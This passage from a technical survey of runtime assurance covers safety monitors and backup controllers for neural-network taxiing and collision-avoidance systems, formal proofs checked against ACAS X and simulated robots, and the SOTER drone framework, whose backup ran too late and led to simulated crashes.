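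Boeing required the neural network taxiing system to stay within 1.5 m of the runway centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues varied conditions such as the time of day in a flight simulator to find ones that made the system fail. Some conditions sent the aircraft far from the centreline, and others sent it off the runway. Retraining the network on these results removed several of the failures, but not all.

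The network's own output is a poor basis for a monitor, because a network that mistakes another line for the centreline will estimate that the aircraft is close to the centreline while it follows the wrong line. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) reports that in many simulations of a similar system, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m to the side of the real centreline.

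Collins Aerospace and its partners therefore gave the aircraft other ways to estimate the same distance. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that use conventional algorithms:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity to track its position. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor looks for the painted line with edge detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and can correct the GPS position.
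- The inertial monitor adds up measured acceleration, and serves when neither of the others is available.

The inertial monitor can fill only a short gap, because its errors grow quickly. For example, a constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of 1.5 m after 17 seconds.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest estimated confidence. A contingency manager uses that monitor's estimate to work out where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked, then commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoids some unneeded stops, which are undesirable on a runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera's images resemble the training images and helps decide when the aircraft can resume after an intervention.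 Engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code is correct.

To test the design, the team deliberately trained some networks badly. One, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. The monitors predicted that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline, and the contingency manager slowed or stopped it. The system also intervened when a network trained only on morning images steered at four in the afternoon. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) published the work as *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Cofer concludes that the architecture can keep the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

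These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but Cofer gives no rates for missed excursions or unneeded stops. The chosen defect was also convenient, because the time of day does not affect the GPS monitor. Worn runway paint could mislead both the network and the computer-vision monitor. If GPS were also unavailable, only the inertial estimate, which drifts, would remain.

The project also tested its methods on a small real aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the safety system detected an obstacle and steered around it. When something obscured the camera, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

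Cofer warns that engineers may be unable to build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network, which would be a problem for the whole approach. Taxiing avoids this problem because the monitor can be less precise than the network and still be useful, as long as its error is small compared with the distance to the edge of the runway. The backup is also easy to build, since an aircraft on the ground can stop.

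### Avoiding other aircraft

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the next project needed a different backup. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a Boeing network that steers an aircraft around another and returns it to its original route. The network learned in a simplified two-dimensional simulator that limited turns to 3 degrees per second, although the real aircraft could turn at 5. The developers left this margin so that the real aircraft could fly whatever the network planned.

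The system takes less than 60 milliseconds to produce a route of 20 waypoints covering the next 400 seconds, and the ordinary autopilot moves the controls to follow it. This suits runtime assurance because a monitor can examine the whole route before the aircraft flies any of it.

The network succeeded in 98 percent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Osipychev and colleagues consider the remaining 2 percent too many for the system to work alone and call for a safety layer on top. Their own analysis suggests that such a layer would have limited effect on these failures, because in most of them the other aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. If so, the network's aircraft was already outside the safe set when the encounter began, and preventing the failure would have required detecting the other aircraft sooner.

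Boeing demonstrated the network on a Cessna Caravan in Washington state in 2021. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the safety layer that Collins built for collision avoidance. The layer predicts the paths of both aircraft, compares the network's plan with a backup planner's, and selects which to fly. The demonstrations included a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network, but Cofer's slides give no separation distances or success rates.

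The slides do report a mathematical analysis of the network. It confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction. It also found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. The developers had not intended this, and a safety layer has to catch faults of this kind.

### Products and a crash

Shield AI, one of the developers whose agents flew on the X-62A, is building a commercial safety layer for its Hivemind flight software with a firm led by Mark Skoog, who managed NASA's Auto GCAS project. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), a company blog post, reports three tests that year. In June, the system gave correct "pull up" warnings on a light aircraft. In August, it overrode Hivemind on a small remote-controlled aircraft that was heading for simulated terrain. In November, it avoided air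 traffic on the right and terrain at the same time by turning left and climbing, which is relevant to the problem of combining rules. Shield AI planned to offer the system to customers by mid-2026.

The software beneath such a layer also has to be right, as a crash on 6 April 2026 showed. General Atomics' YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter prototype, crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Defense One (2026) reported that the company and the Air Force investigated jointly. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

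General Atomics did not blame a learned component for the YFQ-42 crash. The crash is relevant to runtime assurance because the autopilot at fault also contains the protections that keep commands within the aircraft's limits. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports that this autopilot was a new design that had flown only about 43 times, whereas the company's standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 times. The X-62A team, by contrast, had put new agents under a protection system more than 20 years old.

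### Standards and regulators

Under certification rules, developers must show that aircraft software meets its requirements and does nothing else. One check is whether the tests have exercised all of the code. Cofer points out that this check is useless for a neural network, because tests can easily run every line of its code without revealing how it will respond to a new input. With runtime assurance, developers can instead base their argument on the architecture around the network.

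The industry standard for this argument is ASTM F3269, first issued in 2017. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing, explains the reasoning behind a revision of the standard. Shield AI is building its system to the 2021 edition. In 2020, Cofer described the standard's goal as having the FAA accept a compliant safety layer as sufficient, so that developers could change the complex software inside it without recertifying the aircraft. The standard can achieve this only if the FAA agrees.

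*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have issued initial guidance on certifying AI. AS6983, an industry standard for machine learning, had still not been published in August 2026. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Researchers have shown that machine learning can fit the conventional certification process up to level C, and only for selected uses such as recognising runway signs.

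In its guidance, EASA also asks for evidence about the network itself that a monitor alone does not provide, including limits on how far its performance may drop on new data and proof that it behaves stably across its operating conditions. Cofer expected small networks with a few numerical inputs to meet such demands first, and networks that process images to remain unable to meet them for the most critical uses. On that view, Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which has eight inputs, would be easier to certify than its taxiing network, even though taxiing has the simpler fallback.

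Christensen and colleagues propose a way to avoid the problem when engineers already have a table of correct answers but it is too large for an aircraft's computer. A network stores most of the table in compressed form, and a small second table holds the correct answer for every entry the network gets wrong. The system checks the second table first, so its output is correct for every entry in the original table. The method does not work for camera images, because no complete table exists for them.

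Certification is also an obstacle for military aircraft. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) calls neural-network controllers "difficult or impossible to certify" under the US military's airworthiness criteria. It proposes a structured safety argument that relies partly on a runtime filter.

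## Mathematical proofs set against an airliner warning system and a simulated car

Tests and simulations cover only the situations that engineers try. A mathematical proof can cover every situation that a model describes, including infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, but it applies to a real machine only as far as the model matches it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their partners have twice measured the gap between model and system, by comparing one set of proofs with ACAS X, which advises airline pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and another with a simulated car whose physics was more complicated than the model's.

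### A logic for programs that steer

Both projects use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving claims about programs that steer moving objects. A model in this language uses program steps to describe decisions and differential equations to describe how quantities such as distance change between decisions.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, use the example of a robot driving towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and at most ε seconds pass between two decisions. If d is at least εV, the robot may choose any speed v from 0 to V. Otherwise it must stop. The distance then shrinks at the rate v until the next decision. The claim to prove is:

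d ≥ 0 → [(decide; move)*] d ≥ 0

The arrow means "if … then". The star means that deciding and moving repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the statement after them holds after every possible run. The proof is inductive, like the general argument for runtime assurance. The robot drives only if it has at least εV of room, which is the most it can cover before its next decision. If it stops, it covers no distance. In both cases, d stays at or above zero.

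The proof covers every controller that respects the test. It also covers every top speed V and every delay ε, because it leaves both as symbols. The program KeYmaera X checks the steps of such proofs.

Engineers who change a design normally have to check its safety again. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, describe a way to reduce this work. The old safety proof also applies to the new program if the old program could produce every result that the new one can.

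### Advice from a table

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA developed ACAS X as its successor. Both give only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The pilot has to carry out this advice, whereas Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself. Any proof about ACAS X therefore needs an assumption about how quickly and how hard the pilot responds.

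TCAS follows rules based on the geometry of the flight paths. ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores, as Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) explain in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The designers estimated how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn. They set a small penalty for each advisory, because advisories disturb pilots, and a large one for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A computer then calculated a score for every advisory in every situation in the table. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest entries and normally issues the advisory with the best score.

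Like the timing of Auto GCAS, the table is therefore a compromise between preventing collisions and not disturbing pilots. It covers 648,591,384,375 situations, each a combination of seven quantities, including the distance between the aircraft, their difference in height and the previous advisory. Testing every path through the program would reveal little about its behavior, because most of the important decisions depend on the numbers in the table.

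### Where following the advice is safe

For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near mid-air collision. They proved these regions safe in differential dynamic logic and then checked whether the table's advice fell within them, rather than trying to prove the whole table correct.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, directly towards each other, closing at 800 feet per second. One pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more. At exactly a quarter of g, the climbing aircraft reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. The other aircraft must still be more than 500 feet away then, so the advisory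 is safe only if the two were at least about 4,900 feet apart when the pilot received it.

A slow response greatly increases the required gap. The version with a 3-second delay allows for a pilot who pushes into a descent at a third of g as the delay begins. The aircraft then needs about 17 seconds to get 100 feet above its original height, and the required gap is about 14,100 feet.

The researchers derived general formulas for these regions, so a computer could check each table entry with simple arithmetic instead of predicting every path the aircraft might take.

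### Results at 648 billion points

Jeannin and colleagues defined a counterexample as a situation in which the table's advice fails the safety check although some other advisory would pass. They found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3 percent of the points, with a 3-second pilot delay, and 2.4 percent with an immediate response.

The other 97.7 percent are not all safe, because they include "unresolvable" points, at which no advisory passes, for example because two aircraft are already too close to avoid each other. In a follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues counted unresolvable points separately. They checked about 196 billion points at which the system had not been advising the pilot to do anything. With the same delay and limit on the pilot's acceleration, they found about 15 billion counterexamples and 11.6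 billion unresolvable points. The advice passed at the remaining 86 percent or so.

These percentages are shares of the points in a table, not of flights. The designers spaced the points more closely where the danger is greater, and many of the combinations rarely occur in the air. A counterexample rate of 2.3 percent therefore does not mean the advice is unsafe in 2.3 percent of encounters.

### An advisory that creates a collision course

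In one counterexample, an aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second. Another aircraft is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and is descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap shrinks by 180 feet per second. If both continue as they are, they reach the same height after 12 seconds, still more than 1,800 feet apart, and pass each other after about 22 seconds with about 1,000 feet of height between them.

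The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once and reduces the climb at a quarter of g, the aircraft takes about 6 seconds to level off and gains another 155 feet, while the other aircraft keeps descending. When they pass, the descending aircraft is 89 feet above the first aircraft's original height, and less than 70 feet separates them vertically. Without the advisory they would have passed safely.

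Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to inaccurate estimates of when the two aircraft would meet horizontally. According to the 2015 paper, the developers were improving those estimates as a result. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour independently in simulations, according to the 2016 paper. Simulation could therefore find this fault too, but the proof allowed a much more thorough search for others.

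Some counterexamples involve missing advice. In one, another aircraft is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The table gives no advisory, which leaves the pilot free to climb. An instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute would prevent a near mid-air collision if given immediately, but it comes too late if the pilot first climbs for even one second.

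### How many counterexamples are dangerous

Most of the counterexamples probably do not describe a danger in flight, because the comparison made the strict assumption that each advisory was the last one the pilot would receive. ACAS X can issue new advice every second, and its designers intended it to start with mild advice and strengthen it if necessary. The researchers ran many of the counterexamples through the full system, and later advisories resolved many of those.

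For the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues therefore also counted the points at which even a second advisory might not correct the first. The number fell from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. In one remaining case, two descending aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and slowly converging. One pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the table's advice is to maintain that descent. The system can later request a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, which is not enough to get clear. An initial advisory to climb would have worked.

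Other assumptions could make the system look better or worse than it is:

- Both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, and the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed. A turn could remove a predicted collision or create a new one.
- During the delay, the pilot may make the worst possible movement. This produces counterexamples that a normal pilot would rarely meet.
- The system knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft, which real sensors do not provide.
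- The check covers only the points in the table. The advice between them comes from interpolation, and an advisory can win there even if it wins at none of the surrounding points.

The researchers also examined an early version of the system, which its developers call run 13. They gave the developers sets of counterexamples to use as stress tests, and reported that discussing these cases had already led to design improvements.

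Jeannin and colleagues also discussed three ways to add the safe regions to ACAS X. Developers could penalise unsafe advice when they compute the table, or the system could either adjust the scores in flight or check the final advisory and replace it if it fails. The last option is runtime assurance, with the table as the primary controller. They considered it the cleanest in theory, but it would need an extra component.

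Later proofs dropped the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat an encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They prove that, from suitable starting positions, one pilot can avoid a collision whatever the other does. The proof requires a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, since no strategy is certain to escape a more agile aircraft.

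### Advisories withheld near the ground

The comparison also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, including those it makes near the ground. A proof that an advisory is safe doesn't protect an aircraft when the system suppresses advisories, as TCAS does at low altitude.

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The jet carried TCAS II, which gives two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for another aircraft, and a resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or level off. TCAS blocks resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

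The jet's crew received a traffic advisory 19.2 seconds before the collision, at a height of about 450 feet. The airline's rules did not allow them to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They were busy lining up with the runway, and the lights of the city made the helicopter hard to see. When investigators interviewed pilots at the airline, many did not know the height below which the system blocks resolution advisories.

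In a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) said the system "worked as designed". The designers had chosen the limits to prevent nuisance advisories, which aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger in landing aircraft. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would allow lower limits, but the NTSB found that nobody had ever adjusted them.

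The airliner version of ACAS X has the same limits. Wagner reports that in simulations it gave the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II. Lowering the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90 percent, but Wagner does not say how many extra nuisance advisories this would cause. A helicopter version still in development cut the risk by more than half without any change to the jet's equipment.

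The blocked advisories were only one part of the accident. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. The accident shows how hard it is to choose the right rule to verify, which is one of the six conditions. Requiring every advisory to be safe is different from requiring the system to issue an advisory whenever one would help.

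### Two monitors for a wheeled robot

The researchers compared their proofs with ACAS X, which already existed. For ground robots, they started with a proof and generated a monitor from it. A tool called ModelPlex turns a proved model into conditions that a computer can check while the robot moves. VeriPhy then turns those conditions into machine code, with proofs that the translation preserves them.

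The result contains two monitors. The controller monitor checks commands. For the robot approaching an obstacle, it accepts a speed of zero at any time and a speed between 0 and V if d is at least εV. If a command fails this check, the monitor replaces it with the backup command, which is to stop. The proof still applies because the model includes stopping as a choice.

The plant monitor checks whether successive sensor readings are consistent with the model of the physical world ("plant" is an engineering term for the machine and its surroundings). If t seconds have passed since the last decision, the robot must have at least v(ε − t) of distance left, which is enough to last until the next decision is due. The monitor also checks that t has not exceeded ε.

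Suppose ε is 0.22 seconds and the robot is driving at its top speed of 25 cm per second. The controller monitor lets it continue when it is 6 cm from an obstacle, because εV is 5.5 cm. After 0.2 seconds the robot should be 1 cm from the obstacle, and the plant monitor requires at least 0.5 cm. If the obstacle has meanwhile moved 1 cm towards the robot, the distance is zero and the check fails. The plant monitor has correctly detected that the model no longer describes the world, but the robot has already touched the obstacle.

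The same movement does not trigger the monitor when the obstacle is far away, because the robot still has enough room and can use the new distance for its next decision. The monitor is designed to allow some difference because real sensor readings always differ slightly from predictions, and a monitor that required the exact predicted distance would fail constantly.

VeriPhy also accounts for the limited precision of computers, which proofs about physics often leave out. The proofs use exact real numbers, but the generated program represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound. If the bounds are too far apart to decide whether a command is safe, the program treats it as unsafe.

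Bohrer and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the sensors and motors work correctly and that the untrusted controller cannot change the monitor's memory.

### A simulated car on three courses

The first VeriPhy model assumed a slow robot that drove in a straight line and could change its speed instantly. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to a car that accelerates and follows curves. A planner gives the car a series of waypoints, joined by straight lines and arcs, with a range of permitted speeds at each. The car may deviate from this path by up to a fixed tolerance, 1 m in the experiments.

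The controller monitor uses much the same calculation as a car approaching a wall. Let T be the time until the next decision, a the proposed acceleration, B the braking power and L the upper speed limit at the waypoint. On a straight road, a car that will be above the limit must satisfy:

vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − L²)/(2B) + tolerance ≤ distance to the waypoint

The first two terms give the distance covered before the next decision, and the third gives the distance needed to slow to the limit. If a car at 20 m/s accelerates at 3 m/s² for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 28 m in total to slow to a limit of 10 m/s. The researchers also proved that suitable commands can always bring a moving car to a waypoint still ahead of it while obeying the speed limits. Without such a proof, a monitor could be safe only because it prevented the car from making progress.

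They tested the monitor in AirSim, a driving simulator built by other developers with its own, more detailed physics. One automatic controller switched between steering hard left and hard right. Another steered in proportion to its error and ran at three speed settings. Amateur human drivers also drove the car for comparison. The table shows how often the two monitors' checks failed.

| Course and monitor | Hard left/right | Proportional, slow | Proportional, medium | Proportional, fast | Human |
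|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, controller monitor | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.14% |
| Rectangle, plant monitor | 36.8% | 8.23% | 8.5% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, controller monitor | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 3.61% |
| Tight turns, plant monitor | 18.6% | 3.95% | 6.8% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Large clover, controller monitor | did not finish | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.19% | 0.29% |
| Large clover, plant monitor | did not finish | 66% | 66% | 66% | 48% |

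The controller monitor rarely rejected a command from the automatic controllers. The simulated car's motion departed from the model far more often, in 4 to 66 percent of checks. The model assumes that a car follows smooth arcs, and the simulated car followed them less closely when it steered roughly or drove fast. On the clover, a course with wide curves, the proportional controller averaged 29.5 m/s (106 km/h) at all three settings.

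Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations on any course, but their safety theorem guarantees only that the car's speed is within the limits whenever the car is within the tolerance of its waypoint. Missing the waypoint completely is not a violation, so the hard-left/hard-right controller was not counted as unsafe when it failed to follow the long curves of the clover and never finished. The theorem also doesn't cover obstacle avoidance, because that depends on the planner choosing safe waypoints.

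### Was the verified monitor wrong?

The proofs were correct, but they guarantee that the car satisfies the safety rule only if the physics matches the model. At two out of three checks on the clover, the physics did not match the model, so the proofs no longer guaranteed anything about what would happen next. The plant monitor correctly reported the mismatch.

Bohrer and colleagues write that the formal guarantees apply "most of the time" and that the plant monitor detects the "few cases" in which they do not. That is fair for the slow controller on the tight turns, where about 4 percent of plant monitor checks failed, but not for the clover, where the guarantees applied only about a third of the time.

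The lack of safety violations on the clover therefore can't be credited mainly to the proofs. The controllers may have driven well enough to avoid violations, and the emergency braking may have helped. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

When the plant monitor's check fails, part of the guarantee still holds. If the sensors are accurate, the machine was safe up to the last check it passed, and the program reports the first departure from the model. The response after that is a best effort. The 2018 program leaves its control loop and lets other, unverified software attempt a recovery. The simulated car braked and later returned to normal control. Braking is usually sensible, but the proof that it works relies on the model that has just failed. Engineers would need further assumptions to prove that the car is still safe, such as how far the brakes can depart from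 the model.

A larger tolerance would make the plant monitor fail less often, and it would require no new proof because the theorem holds for any positive tolerance. But it would allow the car to stray further from its path. A more accurate model would avoid this extra deviation but would be harder to prove safe.

The guarantee also assumes perfect sensing, and the plant monitor cannot fully check this assumption because it relies on the same sensors. If a distance sensor always reads 3 cm too far, the measured distance still shrinks at the expected rate, so both monitors can accept every step until the robot hits the obstacle. AirSim did not simulate sensor errors, so the failure rates in the table show only how often the car's motion departed from the model. On a real car, sensor errors could raise these rates or, like the constant offset, go unnoticed.

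### Tests on real vehicles

The 2018 project had already tested the simpler monitor on a GoPiGo3, a small commercial robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 cm per second. Its distance readings could be wrong by 3 cm, so the researchers added a safety margin of about that size.

Bohrer and colleagues tried two controllers, one of which was deliberately faulty and accelerated to top speed near the obstacle. The monitor took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. They conclude that the monitor did not raise too many false alarms. The conditions favoured the model, because a robot this slow can stop almost instantly, as the model assumes.

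The paper is less clear about simulations in which obstacles behaved maliciously or sensor errors were large. According to the text, the backup kept the robot safe after the plant monitor failed, but according to a figure caption, the environment caused a collision. An obstacle that keeps moving towards the robot can still hit it after it stops.

A later project used a vehicle one-fifth the size of a car. In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues adapted a formally verified backup controller from earlier work on aircraft. The primary controller combined progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles into a single score, so it sometimes gave up safety margin for better performance, much as the ACAS X table does. The backup took over when only a restricted set of actions could still guarantee that the vehicle avoided a collision. Its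 calculations allowed for uncertainty in how the vehicle and the obstacles would move.

The team tested the system in simulation and on the physical vehicle in 2023. Genin and colleagues report that the backup "significantly reduces the number of collisions" in difficult simulated scenarios, but they also describe it as excluding the possibility of collisions. If some collisions remained, as the word "reduces" suggests, at least one assumption behind the proof did not hold in those scenarios.

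## A surveillance drone whose backup controller ran too late

Even a controller proven safe can fail if the computer doesn't run it on time. SOTER, a programming framework for robots, comes with a theorem that a drone built with it stays safe. In 104 hours of simulated flight, such a drone crashed 34 times. Before each crash, the monitor had signaled the backup controller to take over, but the computer ran the backup too late.

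### Inside a SOTER module

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere designed SOTER to let programmers safely use unverified components, such as third-party planning software. Each of these components goes into a module, a small Simplex architecture whose monitor is called the decision node.

The programmer defines a safe region, in which the backup must be able to keep the machine forever, and a smaller "safer" region inside it. The decision node runs once every Δ seconds and follows two rules:

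- If the primary controller is in charge and any commands at all could take the machine out of the safe region within 2Δ, switch to the backup.
- If the backup is in charge and the machine has reached the safer region, return control to the primary controller.

The first rule looks two intervals ahead because a danger that arises just after one check goes unnoticed until the next, up to Δ later, and the backup may then need up to another Δ to run.

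The second rule prevents the backup from handing over a machine that is still in danger. From the safer region, no command can take the machine out of the safe region within 2Δ, so the primary controller keeps control for at least one interval. The backup must also be able to bring the machine to the safer region from anywhere in the safe region, or it might keep control forever.

### What a longer interval costs

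A longer Δ makes the decision node switch to the backup farther from the wall. The car in the example needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. If its primary controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and Δ is 0.1 s, the decision node has to allow for 0.2 s of full acceleration, so it switches to the backup at any distance below 30.6 m. If Δ is 0.5 s, it has to allow for 1 s of full acceleration, and the distance rises to 54.6 m.

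With a long interval, the cautious backup therefore flies the drone in more of the space near obstacles. Shortening the interval lets the primary controller fly more, but control may switch between the two more often, and the computer has to run the decision node and the backup more frequently.

SOTER's developers measured how much it slowed the drone on a short test route. The drone took 10 s on average with the primary controller alone, which risked collisions, and 24 s with the backup alone. With SOTER switching between them, it took 14 s.

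### Three modules on one drone

The surveillance drone had three modules. The first guarded against collisions that could be caused by the routines that fly the drone between waypoints, which came from PX4, an open-source autopilot. The second landed the drone if the most charge it could use within 2Δ would leave too little to land from its maximum height. The third guarded against faulty routes from the route planner, in which the developers had planted bugs that made some routes run into obstacles.

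A second theorem lets developers verify such modules separately. If every module satisfies its own rule and no two modules control the same output, the whole system satisfies all the rules. Each module's proof already allows the rest of the system to do anything, so it still holds when other modules are added and restrict what the rest can do.

The theorem does not cover modules that have to switch together, like the backup planner and backup navigation controller on the rover that Phan and colleagues describe. The SOTER paper leaves coordinated switching to future work.

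### 34 crashes in 104 hours

In the main test, the simulated drone flew about 1,505 km between randomly chosen points. The developers counted 109 interventions in which a backup took over and avoided a potential failure. They also counted 34 crashes, one every 44 km or about one every three hours.

The share of interventions that failed depends on whether the count of 109 includes the 34 crashes. It seems not to, because the developers describe all 109 as cases that avoided a failure. In that case, 34 of 143 interventions failed, or 24 percent. If the 109 do include the crashes, the share is 31 percent.

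These figures do not show how many crashes SOTER prevented, because the paper gives no crash count for the same flights without it. Some of the 109 interventions were probably unnecessary, because the decision node switches to the backup controller whenever some possible command could be dangerous, even if the primary controller is about to turn away from the obstacle.

The primary controller was in charge more than 96 percent of the time. The developers take this as evidence that SOTER provides safety without sacrificing performance. The figure supports the claim about performance, but it is weak evidence of safety, because a crash takes so little time that even a very unsafe drone could reach the same percentage.

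### Why the theorem is still true

In the theorem's model, every program has a timetable, and the clock does not advance until every program due at that moment has run, so the backup cannot run late. The drone's software relied on the timers of an ordinary operating system, which do not guarantee that programs run on schedule.

In the car example, an extra delay of 0.3 s is enough to cause a crash. Suppose Δ is 0.1 s and the decision node signals the switch to the backup 30 m from the wall, with the car holding 20 m/s until it brakes. If the backup starts braking 0.1 s after the signal, the car stops 3 m short of the wall. If the computer is busy and the backup starts 0.4 s after the signal, the car has 22 m left and hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

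According to the developers' diagnosis, all 34 crashes came from a failure of one of the six conditions, timely action. The rule, the model and the backup's manoeuvre could all have been right. The diagnosis does not explain why the computer was late. The simulator may have competed with the drone's software for the same processor. If so, a real drone might do better, although its computer would probably be less powerful.

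### Would a real-time operating system have prevented the crashes?

SOTER's developers believed a real-time operating system could prevent this kind of delay, but they left testing one to future work. Such a system lets engineers give urgent programs priority and work out in advance whether those programs will meet their deadlines.

The next version left the question open. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) adapted the framework to the Robot Operating System (ROS), which despite its name is a layer of software that passes messages between a robot's programs. They tested it in simulation on a drone and a pair of wheeled delivery robots. They call the decision node's answers "near instantaneous" but report neither crash counts nor a test on a real-time operating system.

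In this version, Δ is a number of waypoints instead of a time. The decision node checks whether any of the next Δ waypoints is too close to a wall. This check is weaker than the original because it covers only where the plan leads, not where other commands could take the drone. It also has no explicit allowance for a late backup.

The delivery robots had to avoid each other, stay on a grid and keep enough charge. When they risked breaking several of these rules at once, they followed a fixed order that put avoiding collisions first and keeping charge last. Shivakumar and colleagues chose this order by hand, so the theorem about separate modules does not show that it is safe. For example, a robot could run down its battery while waiting for the other to pass.

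An experiment on a real quadcopter suggests that real-time scheduling is not enough by itself. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) ran a Simplex architecture on a version of Linux modified for real-time use. They gave the backup controller a higher priority than the untrusted software and confined that software to one of the computer's four processor cores. When they started a program on that core that repeatedly read or wrote a large block of memory, the drone began to drift and soon crashed.

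The attack worked because the four cores share one connection to memory, so a program with a core to itself may still have to wait for its data. When Chen and colleagues limited how often the untrusted core could use the memory, the drone wobbled under the same attack but recovered. A deliberate attack is harsher than the ordinary load on SOTER's computer. Chen and colleagues' design also calls for a verified operating system, but they used modified Linux, which is weaker, because no autopilot hardware worked with a verified system.

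The operating system itself can also be at fault. Years before SOTER, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) warned in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that even a formally verified safety program remains vulnerable to errors in the real-time operating system and the processor. They proposed designing the hardware and software together.

### A timer that does not wait for the monitor

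de Niz, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems*, come closest to a cure for SOTER's problem. They start from the fact that a monitor that checks commands has to wait for a command to check. An untrusted controller can therefore delay the monitor as long as it likes, however well engineers protect the monitor's code.

The solution is a timer in a hypervisor, a small trusted program that runs beneath the operating system. If no checked command arrives by a set time, the hypervisor sends a default command, such as an order to hover. A separate check in the operating system's scheduler, whose memory the hypervisor protects from tampering, discards any command that arrives late. The hypervisor can send the default command without the operating system, whereas SOTER's backup runs only if the operating system schedules it.

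To set the timer, engineers start with the deadline and subtract the longest time the default command could take. The drone in the demonstration needed a new command every 50 ms. If the default command could take up to 10 ms, for example, the timer would go off after 40 ms.

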